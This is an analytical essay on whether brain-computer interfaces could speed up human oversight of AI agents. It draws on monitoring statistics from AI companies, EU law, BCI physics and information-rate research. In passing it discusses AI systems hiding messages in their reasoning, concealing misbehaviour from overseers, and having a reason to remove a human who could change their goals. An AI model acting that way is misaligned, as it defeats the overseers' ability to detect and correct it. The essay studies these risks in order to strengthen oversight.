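# Brain-Computer Interfaces as a Route to Human Oversight of AI

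## What overseeing an AI system requires and what brain-computer interfaces do

Human oversight of an AI system is a person's ability to see what the system is doing, judge whether it is acceptable, and change or stop it in time. A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into input for a computer. Some BCIs also send signals into the brain. The Council of the EU's *From vision to reality* (2024), a research paper for policymakers, mentions a 1977 experiment in which a person moved a cursor on a screen using only brain activity. Most BCIs are still used in medicine, mainly for people who have lost movement or speech.

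Some technologists and researchers now propose using BCIs to oversee AI systems, which can act faster than people can follow. A BCI might let an overseer keep up by reading their judgement directly from the brain, or by sending information to the brain without going through the eyes and ears. How much this could help depends on what overseeing involves and how much information a BCI can carry.

### The four steps of oversight

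An overseer has to notice that something has happened, understand it, judge whether it is acceptable, and intervene if it isn't. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) describes nearly the same loop (monitor, assess risk, decide, intervene) and gives an example from radiology. An AI tool checks head scans for bleeding. A radiologist sees that the tool has misread one, works out that the error endangers the patient, decides to override the tool, and changes the report.

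Noticing requires a cue that reaches the person while there is still time to act on it. In the largest AI companies, that cue now usually comes from another AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic on its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Automated monitors there flag one or two of every thousand transcripts of agent activity, or roughly 100,000 a week, and people review about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. These are the company's own numbers and cover only its most-used internal platform, but the share reviewed is so small that these limits hardly matter. A faster link between a reviewer and a computer does not help with transcripts that no reviewer opens.

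Understanding an agent requires knowing what it was trying to do, what it did earlier and what its next action will change. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what an overseer would have to follow, including the agent's written reasoning, choice of tools, plans and exchanges with other software, all of which arrive faster than people can review them. Even a simple-sounding question, such as why the agent chose a particular tool, can be impossible to answer in practice. Experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its stated plan.

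To judge an AI system, an overseer needs a standard to judge by and must be in a fit state to apply it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs causal power over the system, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to avert the risk. They illustrate the need for self-control with someone who watches a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind drifts off. That overseer may fail even with all the data and a working stop button.

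Intervening requires authority and a control that works. Sterz and colleagues call a broken stop button a "pseudo-option". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks might not work on AI agents at all, and that some actions may be impossible to reverse. The acceptable delay therefore depends on the action. A review a week later may be enough for an action that someone can undo, but the decision on an irreversible action has to come before the agent takes it, which is why *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for confirmation prompts before high-impact steps.

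In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, most of the delay in stopping an AI agent came after a person had started reviewing its behaviour. Pistillo and colleagues quote the company as saying that its monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that. Pistillo and colleagues don't break down those 2.5 hours into understanding, deciding and carrying out the stop, so it's hard to know what would have shortened them. But a BCI that helped the reviewer understand the situation sooner could have saved much more time than one that only sent the reviewer's command a second faster, though it would be far harder to build.

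Companies have a commercial incentive to reduce the time AI systems wait for people. Anthropic reports, as cited by Pistillo and colleagues, that sessions with its Claude model are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input. Speeding up human input is only one possible response. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people need not review every action by hand, since automated checks and limits on an agent's permissions can keep consequential activity within bounds people can assess. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from slower kinds, in which developers watch for trends over many cases and retrain a system, or compliance officers enforce rules. A BCI is clearly relevant to real-time oversight but has very little bearing on the slower kinds.

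### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written a duty of oversight into law. Under Article 14 of its AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems (a legal category, defined mostly by what the system is for) so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, spells out what the overseer must be in a position to do:

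- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses.

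The article more or less covers all four steps, but it gives no numbers. It sets no maximum delay and no minimum share of decisions that a person must see, and requires only that the measures fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. It mentions "appropriate human-machine interface tools", which could presumably include a BCI, though the text doesn't call for one.

The duty does not apply yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but an amending law of 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, set later dates for the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products under Annex I. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the new dates apply to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter.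 Article 14 is in section 2.

### Kinds of brain-computer interface

The international standard *Information technology — Brain-computer interfaces — Vocabulary* (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines a BCI as a direct communication link between the activity of the central nervous system and an external system of software and hardware. A BCI can read brain activity by recording and interpreting it, or write by stimulating the brain to change its activity. A bidirectional BCI does both. Reading depends on a decoder, a trained model that turns the recording into a word, a command or an estimate of a mental state.

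BCIs also differ in what the user must do. An active BCI carries commands the user gives on purpose, for example by imagining a left-hand movement to choose the option on the left. A passive BCI picks up states and reactions the user does not deliberately communicate, such as drowsiness or surprise. ISO/IEC adds a reactive type, which decodes the brain's response to an outside stimulus, such as a flashing letter the user is looking at.

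The distinction between active and passive BCIs is probably the one that matters most for oversight. An active BCI can transmit only what the overseer has already decided, so it has to work better than a keyboard to be useful. A passive BCI might detect a reaction that the overseer hasn't reported yet, or never would. Someone would then have to work out what the reaction was about and whether it should count, because an overseer can be surprised by an agent's action without deciding to stop the agent.

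Finally, BCIs are divided by how far the hardware goes into the body. Non-invasive methods work from outside, with no surgery, injection or genetic change. Minimally invasive ones need a smaller procedure than inserting electrodes into the brain, such as placing a device in a blood vessel or on the brain's surface. Fully invasive ones put electrodes into brain tissue. These boundaries differ between sources, so it is worth checking what "minimally invasive" means in each. The ISO/IEC standard classes electrodes in blood vessels as invasive, while the Council of the EU paper counts devices that use stents and catheters as partially invasive. The standard does not treat an injection of contrast medium as invasive.

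### Why the skull limits the signal

A single neuron's electrical pulse lasts about a millisecond and fades within a fraction of a millimetre of the cell, so no sensor outside the head can pick it out. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, detects the summed current of many thousands of neurons that are active together and lie in the same direction. Bone conducts electricity poorly, so this current spreads sideways on its way out, and each electrode records a mixture from a wide patch of brain. Extra electrodes help only up to a point, because neighbours record nearly the same mixture. Many different patterns of activity inside the head can also produce the same pattern on the scalp.

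Magnetoencephalography (MEG) is attractive because it measures the brain's magnetic fields, which pass through bone almost undistorted. But these fields are hundreds of millions of times weaker than the Earth's, and interference from a passing car or a lift can swamp them. MEG therefore needs heavy magnetic shielding, usually a shielded room, and its sensors still sit centimetres from the neurons that produce the fields.

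Two other methods measure changes in blood oxygen instead of electrical activity. When neurons in a region become more active, oxygen-rich blood flows in over the next few seconds. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects this change with a large scanner, and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) detects it with light shone through the scalp. The light scatters so much that it reaches only the outer layer of the brain. Better engineering cannot remove the delay in either method, because the blood vessels themselves respond slowly.

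The skull limits the use of ultrasound for both recording brain activity and stimulating the brain. Functional ultrasound images blood moving through small vessels. It gets its fine detail from frequencies around 15 megahertz, where the wavelength in tissue is about a tenth of a millimetre. Adult bone absorbs and distorts sound at those frequencies, so in adults the method has generally needed an opening or an acoustic window in the skull. Focused ultrasound for stimulation uses roughly half a megahertz, which gets through bone, but the wavelength is about three millimetres and the focus cannot be much smaller than that.

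The table gives typical values. They are rounded, and individual devices do better or worse.

| Method | Spatial resolution | Delay | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Read** | | | |
| EEG | A few centimetres | Milliseconds | Wearable headset |
| MEG | Roughly 1 cm, finer in good conditions | Milliseconds | Fixed or wearable sensors, in a shielded space |
| fNIRS | 1–3 cm, outer brain only | Seconds (blood flow) | Wearable |
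| fMRI | 1–3 mm | Peak about 5 seconds after the activity | Room-sized scanner |
| Functional ultrasound | 0.1–0.3 mm | Seconds (blood flow) | Small probe, but adults generally need a skull opening or window |
| **Write** | | | |
| Magnetic stimulation | One to a few centimetres, near the surface | Milliseconds | Bench unit with a coil held at the head |
| Electrical stimulation through the scalp | Several centimetres | Immediate field; lasting effects build over minutes | Battery-powered and wearable |
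| Focused ultrasound | A few millimetres across, longer along the beam; reaches deep | Milliseconds to minutes, depending on the protocol | Mostly laboratory equipment |

The millisecond figures in the EEG and MEG rows cover only the measurement delay. A single brain response is usually hard to distinguish from noise, so a decoder often needs a second or more of signal, or several repetitions, to produce useful output. Signal quality also varies greatly between people. The Council of the EU paper cites estimates that 15–30% of individuals may not produce signals robust enough to operate a BCI reliably.

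### The information transfer rate

Researchers compare BCIs by their information transfer rate, the number of bits a user conveys per second or minute. (Behavioural throughput is a different quantity: the rate at which a person makes distinctions that change the outcome of a task, with or without a BCI.) The usual formula, named after the BCI researcher Jonathan Wolpaw, gives the bits in one selection:

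B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of options and P is the probability that the decoder picks the one the user meant. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) derives the formula. With N equally likely options, a perfect selection carries log₂ N bits. When the decoder makes errors, the other two terms are negative and subtract the uncertainty those errors leave.

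For a yes/no answer that a decoder gets right 80% of the time, N is 2, so the first term is 1. The second term is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8, or about −0.26, and the third is 0.2 × log₂ 0.2, or about −0.46. The answer therefore carries about 0.28 bit, compared with 1 bit if the decoder were always right. At 95% accuracy it would carry 0.71 bit, and at 50% it would carry none.

Dividing the bits per selection by the time per selection gives a rate. *Symbiotic Brain-Machine Drawing via Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) describes a system with ten options and four seconds per selection. Its maximum rate is about 0.83 bits per second at perfect accuracy and would be about 0.49 at 80% accuracy. The time must include all pauses and corrections, as it does in *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models*, which studies a system for typing by brain response. Corrections can still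 distort the rate. *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models* shows that when users can delete mistakes, the slower of two people typing the same error-free text can get the higher rate.

The formula assumes that all options are equally likely and that errors fall evenly on the wrong ones. For an overseer, the first assumption is far from true, because most of what a working AI system does is presumably fine. Suppose one action in a hundred is unacceptable. Even a perfect reading of the overseer's yes or no then conveys only about 0.08 bit per action on average. A reading with 80% accuracy conveys about 0.01 bit, whereas the formula gives 0.28. Out of 1,000 actions, the overseer would object to 10, and a decoder with 80% accuracy would pass on 8 of those objections along with 198 false ones.

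## The arguments for and against connecting overseers' brains to AI

### The case for merging

The best-known argument for linking brains to AI is about speed. Elon Musk, the founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, repeated it in an interview with the Chinese broadcaster CCTV on 23 September 2026. According to *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a report by the business news site 每经网, he said that people communicate at about 100 bits per second at most and computers at a trillion, so an AI dealing with a person is like a person talking to a tree. He concluded that any technology that speeds up human communication will improve alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want.

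Musk was talking about an AI that is already friendly and willing to serve people. He is probably right about that kind of AI, since a willing assistant does better work when it gets fuller instructions and waits less for them. But faster instructions wouldn't give an AI with other aims a reason to obey. The size of the speed gap is also a problem for the argument. On Musk's figures it is a factor of ten billion, so an interface that made people a thousand times faster would still leave a factor of ten million. Musk concedes, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), that present devices fall far short of the rate he has in mind and mostly show that the technology can work.

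Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, based his argument for merging with AI on conflict rather than speed in his 2017 essay "The Merge". He wrote that if two species want the same thing and only one can have it, they will clash, so people and AI should be on one team. SoylentNews (2026) quotes his conclusion that "a merge is probably our best-case scenario". Altman has since co-founded a BCI company, Merge Labs, but the essay gives little support to BCIs in particular, because he counted a close friendship with a chatbot as a kind of merge. His argument depends on people and AI ending up with the same interests, and it isn't clear why a physical connection would bring that about.

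The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told the TED conference in 2026 that people will accept implants once their colleagues have them, because the advantages will be too great to compete with. His prediction could come true even if the implants did nothing to keep AI under control. Susan Schneider, who directs a centre on AI and the mind at Florida Atlantic University, told a reporter that the logic of merging with AI to survive struck her as "very twisted".

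The writer Tim Urban gave a much longer account in a 2017 article on Neuralink. niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, calls it the most thorough argument that BCIs would help with alignment. Urban compares a merged AI to an additional layer of the brain. The cortex, which does most of our planning, is more intelligent than the limbic system, which is involved in emotions and drives, yet the two work together. An AI layer might serve the person in the same way. niplav finds the comparison imperfect because the cortex and limbic system don't relate to each other as a person would to a more intelligent system with different goals. The cortex and limbic system also depend on the same body to survive, which gives them a common interest that an AI in a data centre doesn't have.

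*Phase Lock*, a manifesto by the technologist Saturnin Pugnet (2026), is the most recent statement of the case for connecting brains to AI. It distinguishes "alignment-by-control", which constrains a machine from outside, from "alignment-by-integration", which couples human values and intentions to it directly. Pugnet thinks control can hold for a few years but only integration will last, and that people have a brief period in which to settle its terms. He argues that BCIs would help by widening the channel between person and machine, by supplying data from which an AI could learn human intentions, and by revealing how the brain works, which could serve as a blueprint for an aligned AI. The first of these is also Musk's argument. The data and the blueprint could be useful even if people got no faster, so objections to the merge don't necessarily apply to them.

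### Enhancement, merging and aid to alignment

niplav cites a division of these ideas into enhancement, merging and aid to alignment, and it is worth keeping them apart because they need different hardware and fail for different reasons.

Implants that enhance cognition might help overseers follow AI agents they now lose track of, by improving their memory or speeding up their understanding. Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, examines such implants and raises concerns about privacy, autonomy and inequality. A further problem for AI safety is that people who build dangerous systems could use the same implants. niplav estimates that BCIs that raised everyone's intelligence but not their wisdom would do about as much harm as good.

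Merging means joining a person and an AI into one working system, though its advocates rarely explain how.

The most modest of these ideas, aid to alignment, is for researchers to record people's brains and use the recordings to build AI systems that do what people want. This requires only reading the brain, and it might work in several ways.

One reason to connect overseers' brains to AI is to collect a richer approval signal. Many AI systems are trained by having people rate or compare outputs, which pushes the system towards what those people prefer. Besides a yes or no, a brain recording might show how strongly the person approved, or that they hesitated. The same signal could help in "debate", a proposed training method in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges. But brain recordings would have to beat the much cheaper option of asking for a score from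 1 to 10, which already raises the maximum information per answer from one bit for a yes or no to about 3.3 bits.

Brain recordings could also help AI imitate people more closely. Language models learn by imitating human text, which is only the end product of thinking. Developers could instead train a model to predict both a person's words and the brain activity that accompanied them. The hope is that the model would then reach its answers the way people do, rather than through some alien concept that happened to give the same answers in training. Developers could also supply the recording as an extra input and have the model imitate only the words, but they would then have to decide what to supply when nobody is being scanned. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a related idea, in which developers steer a model with recordings of people thinking about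 good things, much as users now steer one with a written prompt.

Brain data might also help with value learning, in which an AI infers what people want from what they say and do. The same behaviour can have different causes. A reviewer who lets an action pass may approve of it or may just be tired, and a brain recording could help distinguish the two. niplav doubts that the brain stores a person's final goals in a form distinct from their habits and their means to other ends, and notes that values may not be stored in any single place. If so, nobody will be able to read values from a scan, but the data could still rule out some wrong guesses.

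All of this happens during training, so a delay of several seconds does no harm, and researchers can average a noisy signal over many people and trials. That makes aid to alignment much easier to attempt with non-invasive equipment than real-time oversight is. Aid to alignment does not replace real-time oversight, however. An AI with better training should need less correction, but someone still has to notice when it goes wrong.

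niplav does mention one use that would count as oversight in the full sense. A person connected to an AI might follow its reasoning as it happens and catch undesirable thoughts, such as an attempt to hide messages in its own reasoning. For this to beat reading a screen, information would presumably have to enter the brain by some faster route than the eyes, and letting an untrusted AI write to its overseer's brain has obvious dangers.

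### Why a faster connection may not be enough

niplav's main objection starts from what a person can already do at a keyboard. They can give an AI feedback, study how it behaves or inspect the network inside it. A person with a BCI would do the same things, perhaps faster. So merging, in most of the forms people propose, is just faster interaction. If nobody knows a kind of interaction that makes an AI safe, then speeding up the kinds we have won't make it much safer.

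The speed-up is also a constant factor. If BCIs make people twice as good at supervising AI, the gain disappears once the AI is twice as fast or twice as capable. If the amount of AI activity that needs review doubles every six months, a twofold speed-up offsets six months of growth, and a tenfold speed-up offsets about 20 months (log₂ 10, or 3.3, doublings). To keep up, the interface would have to improve at the same pace as the AI, and that pace may rise. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks that AI will soon automate AI research, and that this could lead before long to billions of agents that think much faster than people (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

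A BCI may not even double a reviewer's output. The essay *We have to Upgrade* argues that people will lose control of AI unless they become far more intelligent, probably through BCIs. A commenter, apparently Carl Shulman, who writes on AI risk, replied that the bottleneck is how fast people think, not how fast they communicate. Suppose a reviewer spends 59 seconds reading and thinking about an action, then one second pressing a button. A perfect BCI that replaced the button would save less than 2% of the time. To double the reviewer's output, it would also have to cut the reading and thinking time by about half.

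Shulman also argues that an advanced AI that is trying to help will understand ordinary speech, so it has little need of brain signals, while an AI that people don't trust should not have access to their brains at all. The concern about untrusted AI applies mainly to devices that write to the brain. niplav accepts that an AI with read-only access couldn't take over its user through the interface, although it would learn about human psychology more quickly. The claim that a helpful AI has little need of brain signals seems weaker for present systems, since a person may not know, or may not think to mention, what the AI most needs to hear.

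Another objection is that the person would eventually hold the AI back. Once the AI is better than people at most parts of a task, the person limits what the pair can do, and somebody has to keep translating the AI's increasingly strange concepts into human ones. Companies that drop the person will then have the faster product. Shulman expects that enhanced people could keep up with advanced AI for no more than weeks or months. According to niplav, the AI might also have a reason to get rid of its human partner, because a person who can change its goals or block its actions is an obstacle to those goals. This assumes an AI that single-mindedly maximises something, which not every AI need do. For an AI that does, merging is safe only if it was aligned beforehand.

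Finally, "merging" is badly underspecified. niplav looked for a public explanation of how it would work and found none. It could mean that the AI shows a person possible outcomes, reads how desirable each one seems to them, and looks for ways to bring about the favourites. It could also mean that people do the long-term planning while the AI handles the short-term steps, or that a person can overwrite the AI's decisions at any moment. This vagueness is a serious problem for oversight. Reading a preference might take a headset, whereas doing part of an AI's planning would take a fast connection in both directions, and an experiment that supports one provides very little evidence about the other.

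niplav is neither a neuroscientist nor an alignment researcher, as the post admits, and collecting the arguments made its author more favourable to BCIs, raising their estimate of the value of research on them by a factor of perhaps 1.5. The remaining complaint is mostly about priorities. Money spent on BCIs could go to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, which niplav thinks is likely to help in many more situations.

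### Temporary advantages and involuntary signals

A temporary gain from a BCI could still be useful, even though the constant-factor objection shows that a BCI can't keep people level with AI forever. Another comment under *We have to Upgrade* describes "cyborg periods". In any given field, people first outperform AI, then people working with AI outperform AI alone, and finally AI does better without them. During the middle period, a somewhat faster or more attentive overseer could catch errors that would otherwise be missed. Shulman's reply is consistent with this. He thinks that enhancement could help mainly by improving early decisions, such as how to align the first very advanced systems.

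The technology has to arrive before people lose control of AI. *We have to Upgrade* roughly estimates that people will be able to upgrade their minds in 15 years but will lose control of AI in six, so the upgrade would come nine years too late. One commenter, who left a doctorate in neuroscience to work on AI safety, thinks people need to delay the loss of control by about 20 years, and that this would be easier than speeding up the brain research. Another puts the chance of an upgrade within 15 years at essentially zero. These are individual guesses and could all be badly wrong. If they are even roughly right, though, a temporary advantage is a better reason to work on devices that exist now or nearly do, most of which sit outside the skull, than to wait for the implants Musk has in mind. Christiano's proposal to slow AI development would extend the period in which either kind of device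 could help.

Involuntary signals, which passive BCIs pick up, are a better answer to the claim that BCIs add only speed. An overseer may feel uneasy before they can say why, or feel amused and disgusted at once without being able to rate how much of each. In a comment under *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, a participant in a later workshop suggests that a crude signal of disgust or fear from several people could be more trustworthy than feedback from another AI, which developers now use in some training. The commenter adds that this would be fairly easy to test with existing equipment.

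That equipment need not record the brain, however. The same comment proposes simple EEG, but also a watch sensor that measures how well the skin conducts electricity. Pupil size, heart rate and facial expression could also be measured. Anna Wexler, a researcher quoted by SoylentNews in a discussion of privacy, holds that brain data reveals nothing today that other sources can't. If she is right, the argument from involuntary signals supports monitoring overseers' bodies more closely, but it supports using BCIs only if they detect those signals better than a watch or a camera.

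Decoders are also hard to calibrate. To train one to recognise disgust, researchers need examples of disgust, which they usually get by asking people how they feel or by showing them something disgusting. The decoder learns to predict those labels, so when its output conflicts with what the person reports, it is hard to tell which is right. And if an AI hides its misbehaviour well enough to keep the overseer calm, the recording will show no alarm.

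### Expert judgement

Much of the expert opinion on these proposals comes from small workshops. The one in January 2023 brought together 16 technical researchers and specialists for two hours. They sorted their ideas into six groups:

- using BCIs to extract human knowledge;
- enhancing people with neurotechnology;
- studying how people form values;
- "cyborgism", which interleaves human and AI thinking;
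- whole brain emulation, a working copy of a brain in software;
- using BCIs to produce a reward signal, the score that an AI learns to maximise.

The participants then split into groups, and each group ranked all six approaches on a single measure. The approaches they thought would help alignment most were mostly the ones they thought least feasible and slowest to develop. Cyborgism was an exception, because they thought it would be hard to achieve and slow to develop but would not help much.

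Rankings like these can show very little. The 16 participants chose their own rooms, and each list reflects the views of only a handful of them. Nobody chose the room for cost, so the organisers quickly filled in that ranking themselves. Two of the scales ran from 1 to 5 even though there were six groups to rank. With only six groups, the correlation between two rankings must reach about 0.89 for the probability of one that strong arising by chance to be less than one in twenty.

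The definitions also shaped the result. The organisers told participants to judge impact as if success were guaranteed and to ignore how soon AI might arrive, which favours ambitious ideas such as copying a whole brain. For feasibility, participants had to assume that good enough neurotechnology was available, so their low scores reflect doubts about more than the hardware and don't show whether anyone can build it. The pattern is plausible, and the organisers remark that it agrees with common assumptions, but it may only restate those assumptions.

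The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research in this area, ran a larger workshop in Berkeley in May 2024. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, reports that about 60 experts compared four routes to safe AI. They estimated that BCIs would cost more than $1 billion and take more than five years, a detailed emulation of the human brain would cost $2–4 billion and take ten years, and work on giving AI systems human social traits would cost $1 million and take three years. Rao calls these ballpark figures, on which the participants did not all agree, and describes BCIs as an "expensive, time-consuming, and high-risk pathway" to alignment.

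The billion-dollar estimate is for a high-bandwidth connection that both reads from and writes to the brain, which is much more ambitious than an overseer's headset. The working group on BCIs had four listed members, who also covered gene editing in the same session. They defined success as a significant improvement in people's general ability to solve problems. A device that used EEG to flag a reviewer's surprise would have a quite different budget, which the group did not estimate. Jan Kirchner, then at OpenAI, warned the workshop that people might still be at risk from AI even with a direct connection to it.

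Tom Burns's scoping project addresses oversight more directly than either workshop. In his talk for the Foresight Institute, *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety*, Burns sets out to examine whether BCIs could support real-time human oversight and faster intervention within five years, and whether this is technically and economically feasible. The abstract describes a plan for a research roadmap but gives no results, so it doesn't show whether the idea works. If the Berkeley group was right that a high-bandwidth connection will take longer than five years, a plan on Burns's five-year schedule would have to rely on implants already in trials or on devices that read the brain from outside.

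## Measurements of how fast people take in information, judge it and respond

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, collected measurements from most of a century of laboratory experiments, memory contests and video games. In nearly all of them, people worked at roughly 10 bits per second, a tenth of the upper limit Musk gives for human communication. Musk's argument for implants assumes that people think much faster than they can speak or type, so a direct connection to the brain would let more through. Zheng and Meister agree with him that people are slow, but they argue that the limit is in the brain itself, so a faster connection would not remove it.

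### How Zheng and Meister reach 10 bits per second

Zheng and Meister write behavioural throughput as

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the entropy of the person's possible actions in the next second, which measures in bits how unsure an observer would be about them. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the context C, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. If the person makes no mistakes, H(A|C) is zero because the context fully determines their actions.

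Entropy depends on how finely one measures. A movement recorded to the micron has far more possible values than one recorded to the centimetre. Setting a task solves this problem by determining which differences count. When a typist copies a manuscript, pressing a different key counts as a different action, but pressing the same key a millisecond later does not, because the text comes out the same.

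An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. At 5 characters a word and about 1 bit a character, that makes

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

English text carries only about one bit per character because it is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. Expert typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. If 30 keys were equally likely, each character would carry 4.9 bits, and the typist would produce 49 bits per second at the same speed. Most people are slower than this typist. According to The New York Times (2024), the 168,000 volunteers in the typing study that Zheng and Meister used averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second.

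Fingers might be what holds the typist back, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded cube solving, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵ (the preprint misprints the exponent 19 as 16), so identifying one of them takes 65 bits. In his record solve of 2023, Tommy Cherry inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds:

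65 bits ÷ 5.5 s ≈ 11.8 bits/s

He then took about 7.3 seconds to solve it, a rate of 9 bits per second. If his hands had been the main limit, the inspection should have taken a much smaller share of the time. The 5.5 seconds of inspection covered seeing the cube, memorising it and presumably planning the solution, so 11.8 bits per second is not a rate for perception alone. But memorising doesn't seem to be what slows people down. In a contest where players must wait until five minutes after first seeing a pack of cards to recall its order, the 2018 record holder took in the order at 17.7 bits per second.

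### The range of the measurements

Zheng and Meister give these rates and consider such estimates reliable to within a factor of about two.

| Task | Bits per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Taking in information** | | |
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes |
| Inspecting a cube | 11.8 | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds |
| Listening to English | About 13 | 160 words a minute |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds |
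| Reading English | 28–45 | 7–9 letters per glance of 200–250 milliseconds |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 | Usually two objects named after a half-second display |
| **Choosing a response** | | |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | About 5 | Reaction times with 2 to 10 lights |
| **Producing an output** | | |
| Tetris, top-ranked players | About 7 | 36 placements, 3–4 pieces a second |
| Typing English | 10 | 120 words a minute |
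| StarCraft, professional players | 10 | Actions per minute, nearer 17 bits per second at the height of a battle |
| Fast, accurate arm movements | 10–12 | Laboratory tests lasting about 15 seconds |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 | Information per syllable and speaking speed |

Some of these figures are unreliable. The figure for speech (39 bits per second) is higher than the one for listening (13) mainly because the speech study removed less of the redundancy in language. The reading figure implies 336 to 540 words a minute, but Zheng and Meister also write that a speed reader can triple the usual rate to reach 700, which would put ordinary reading at about 233 words a minute, or 19 bits per second. The Tetris figure also appears to be a mistake. A choice among 36 placements carries about 5.2 bits, so three to four pieces a second should give 16 to 21 bits per second. These corrections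 matter little to the main argument, since even 50 bits per second would be tiny compared with the 1.6 billion that Zheng and Meister estimate the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit.

The experiment with lights comes closest to an overseer's last step, choosing a response. William Hick had people press the key that matched whichever light came on, and found that reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lights. At 5 bits per second, each doubling of the options adds about a fifth of a second. An overseer who had already judged an action would therefore need only about a fifth of a second longer to choose between allowing it, pausing it, stopping it and calling a colleague than to choose between just allowing and stopping it.

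But none of these experiments involved people overseeing AI, where judging is the hard part. The tasks all have correct answers, and nearly everything the person sees is relevant. Several of the rates come from champions working for a few seconds at a time, whereas an overseer may spend hours watching harmless activity without knowing what a problem would look like. Zheng and Meister leave out activities such as dancing because it is hard to say what counts as information in them, and the same may be partly true of deciding whether an agent's behaviour is acceptable. If an overseer studies an irreversible action for ten minutes and then refuses it, they have conveyed at most one bit, or less than 0.002 bits per second. That rate doesn't show whether they were right to refuse, or whether five minutes would have been enough.

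### What Zheng and Meister predict for Neuralink

Zheng and Meister call Musk's belief that the fingers hold back a much faster mind "the Musk illusion". A person could have any one of about 1,000 (2¹⁰) different thoughts in the next second, which makes it feel as if they could have them all at once, but the thoughts come one after another. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second even through Neuralink's electrodes, and that a telephone would work just as well.

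Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist whom Zheng and Meister thank in their paper, told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get around this limit. His caution seems right, because the prediction extrapolates from people using their ordinary senses and muscles. The implants that Zheng and Meister cite don't test his prediction either, since they were built for paralysed people and are slower than a good typist. One decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and a speech implant reached half the typist's speed.

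A device worn outside the head can be much slower than a mouse. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people pointed at targets on a screen with each device. The mouse gave 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second and the BCI 0.3 to 0.5. This is only one product, but it shows that a BCI can have a lot of room to improve before it reaches any limit in the brain. For an overseer with working hands, most of that improvement would only make the BCI as fast as a mouse.

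Zheng and Meister make a similar argument about sending information into the brain. Companies spent decades on implants that fed camera images to the retinas of blind patients, all of whom remained legally blind. A computer can instead recognise the objects and people in a scene and describe them aloud, which takes only a few bits per second. By the same reasoning, an overseer would gain more from software that reports, for example, that an agent has just copied a password file than from a faster feed of everything the agent does. But the overseer would then depend on the software to choose what to report.

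### What the measure leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that the figure of 10 bits per second leaves out much of what the brain controls. He told The New York Times that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. He and J. A. Pruszynski published a reply to Zheng and Meister, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025.

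The objection weakens the argument about oversight less than that title suggests. Sauerbrei accepts the low figure for conscious tasks and memories, and told The New York Times that he found that part of the case "pretty airtight". Reading an agent's plan and deciding whether to permit it are conscious tasks, and the signals that keep a person upright do not help them read faster. The objection still allows that a passive BCI might pick up involuntary reactions, which could be valuable even if they carried only a fraction of a bit.

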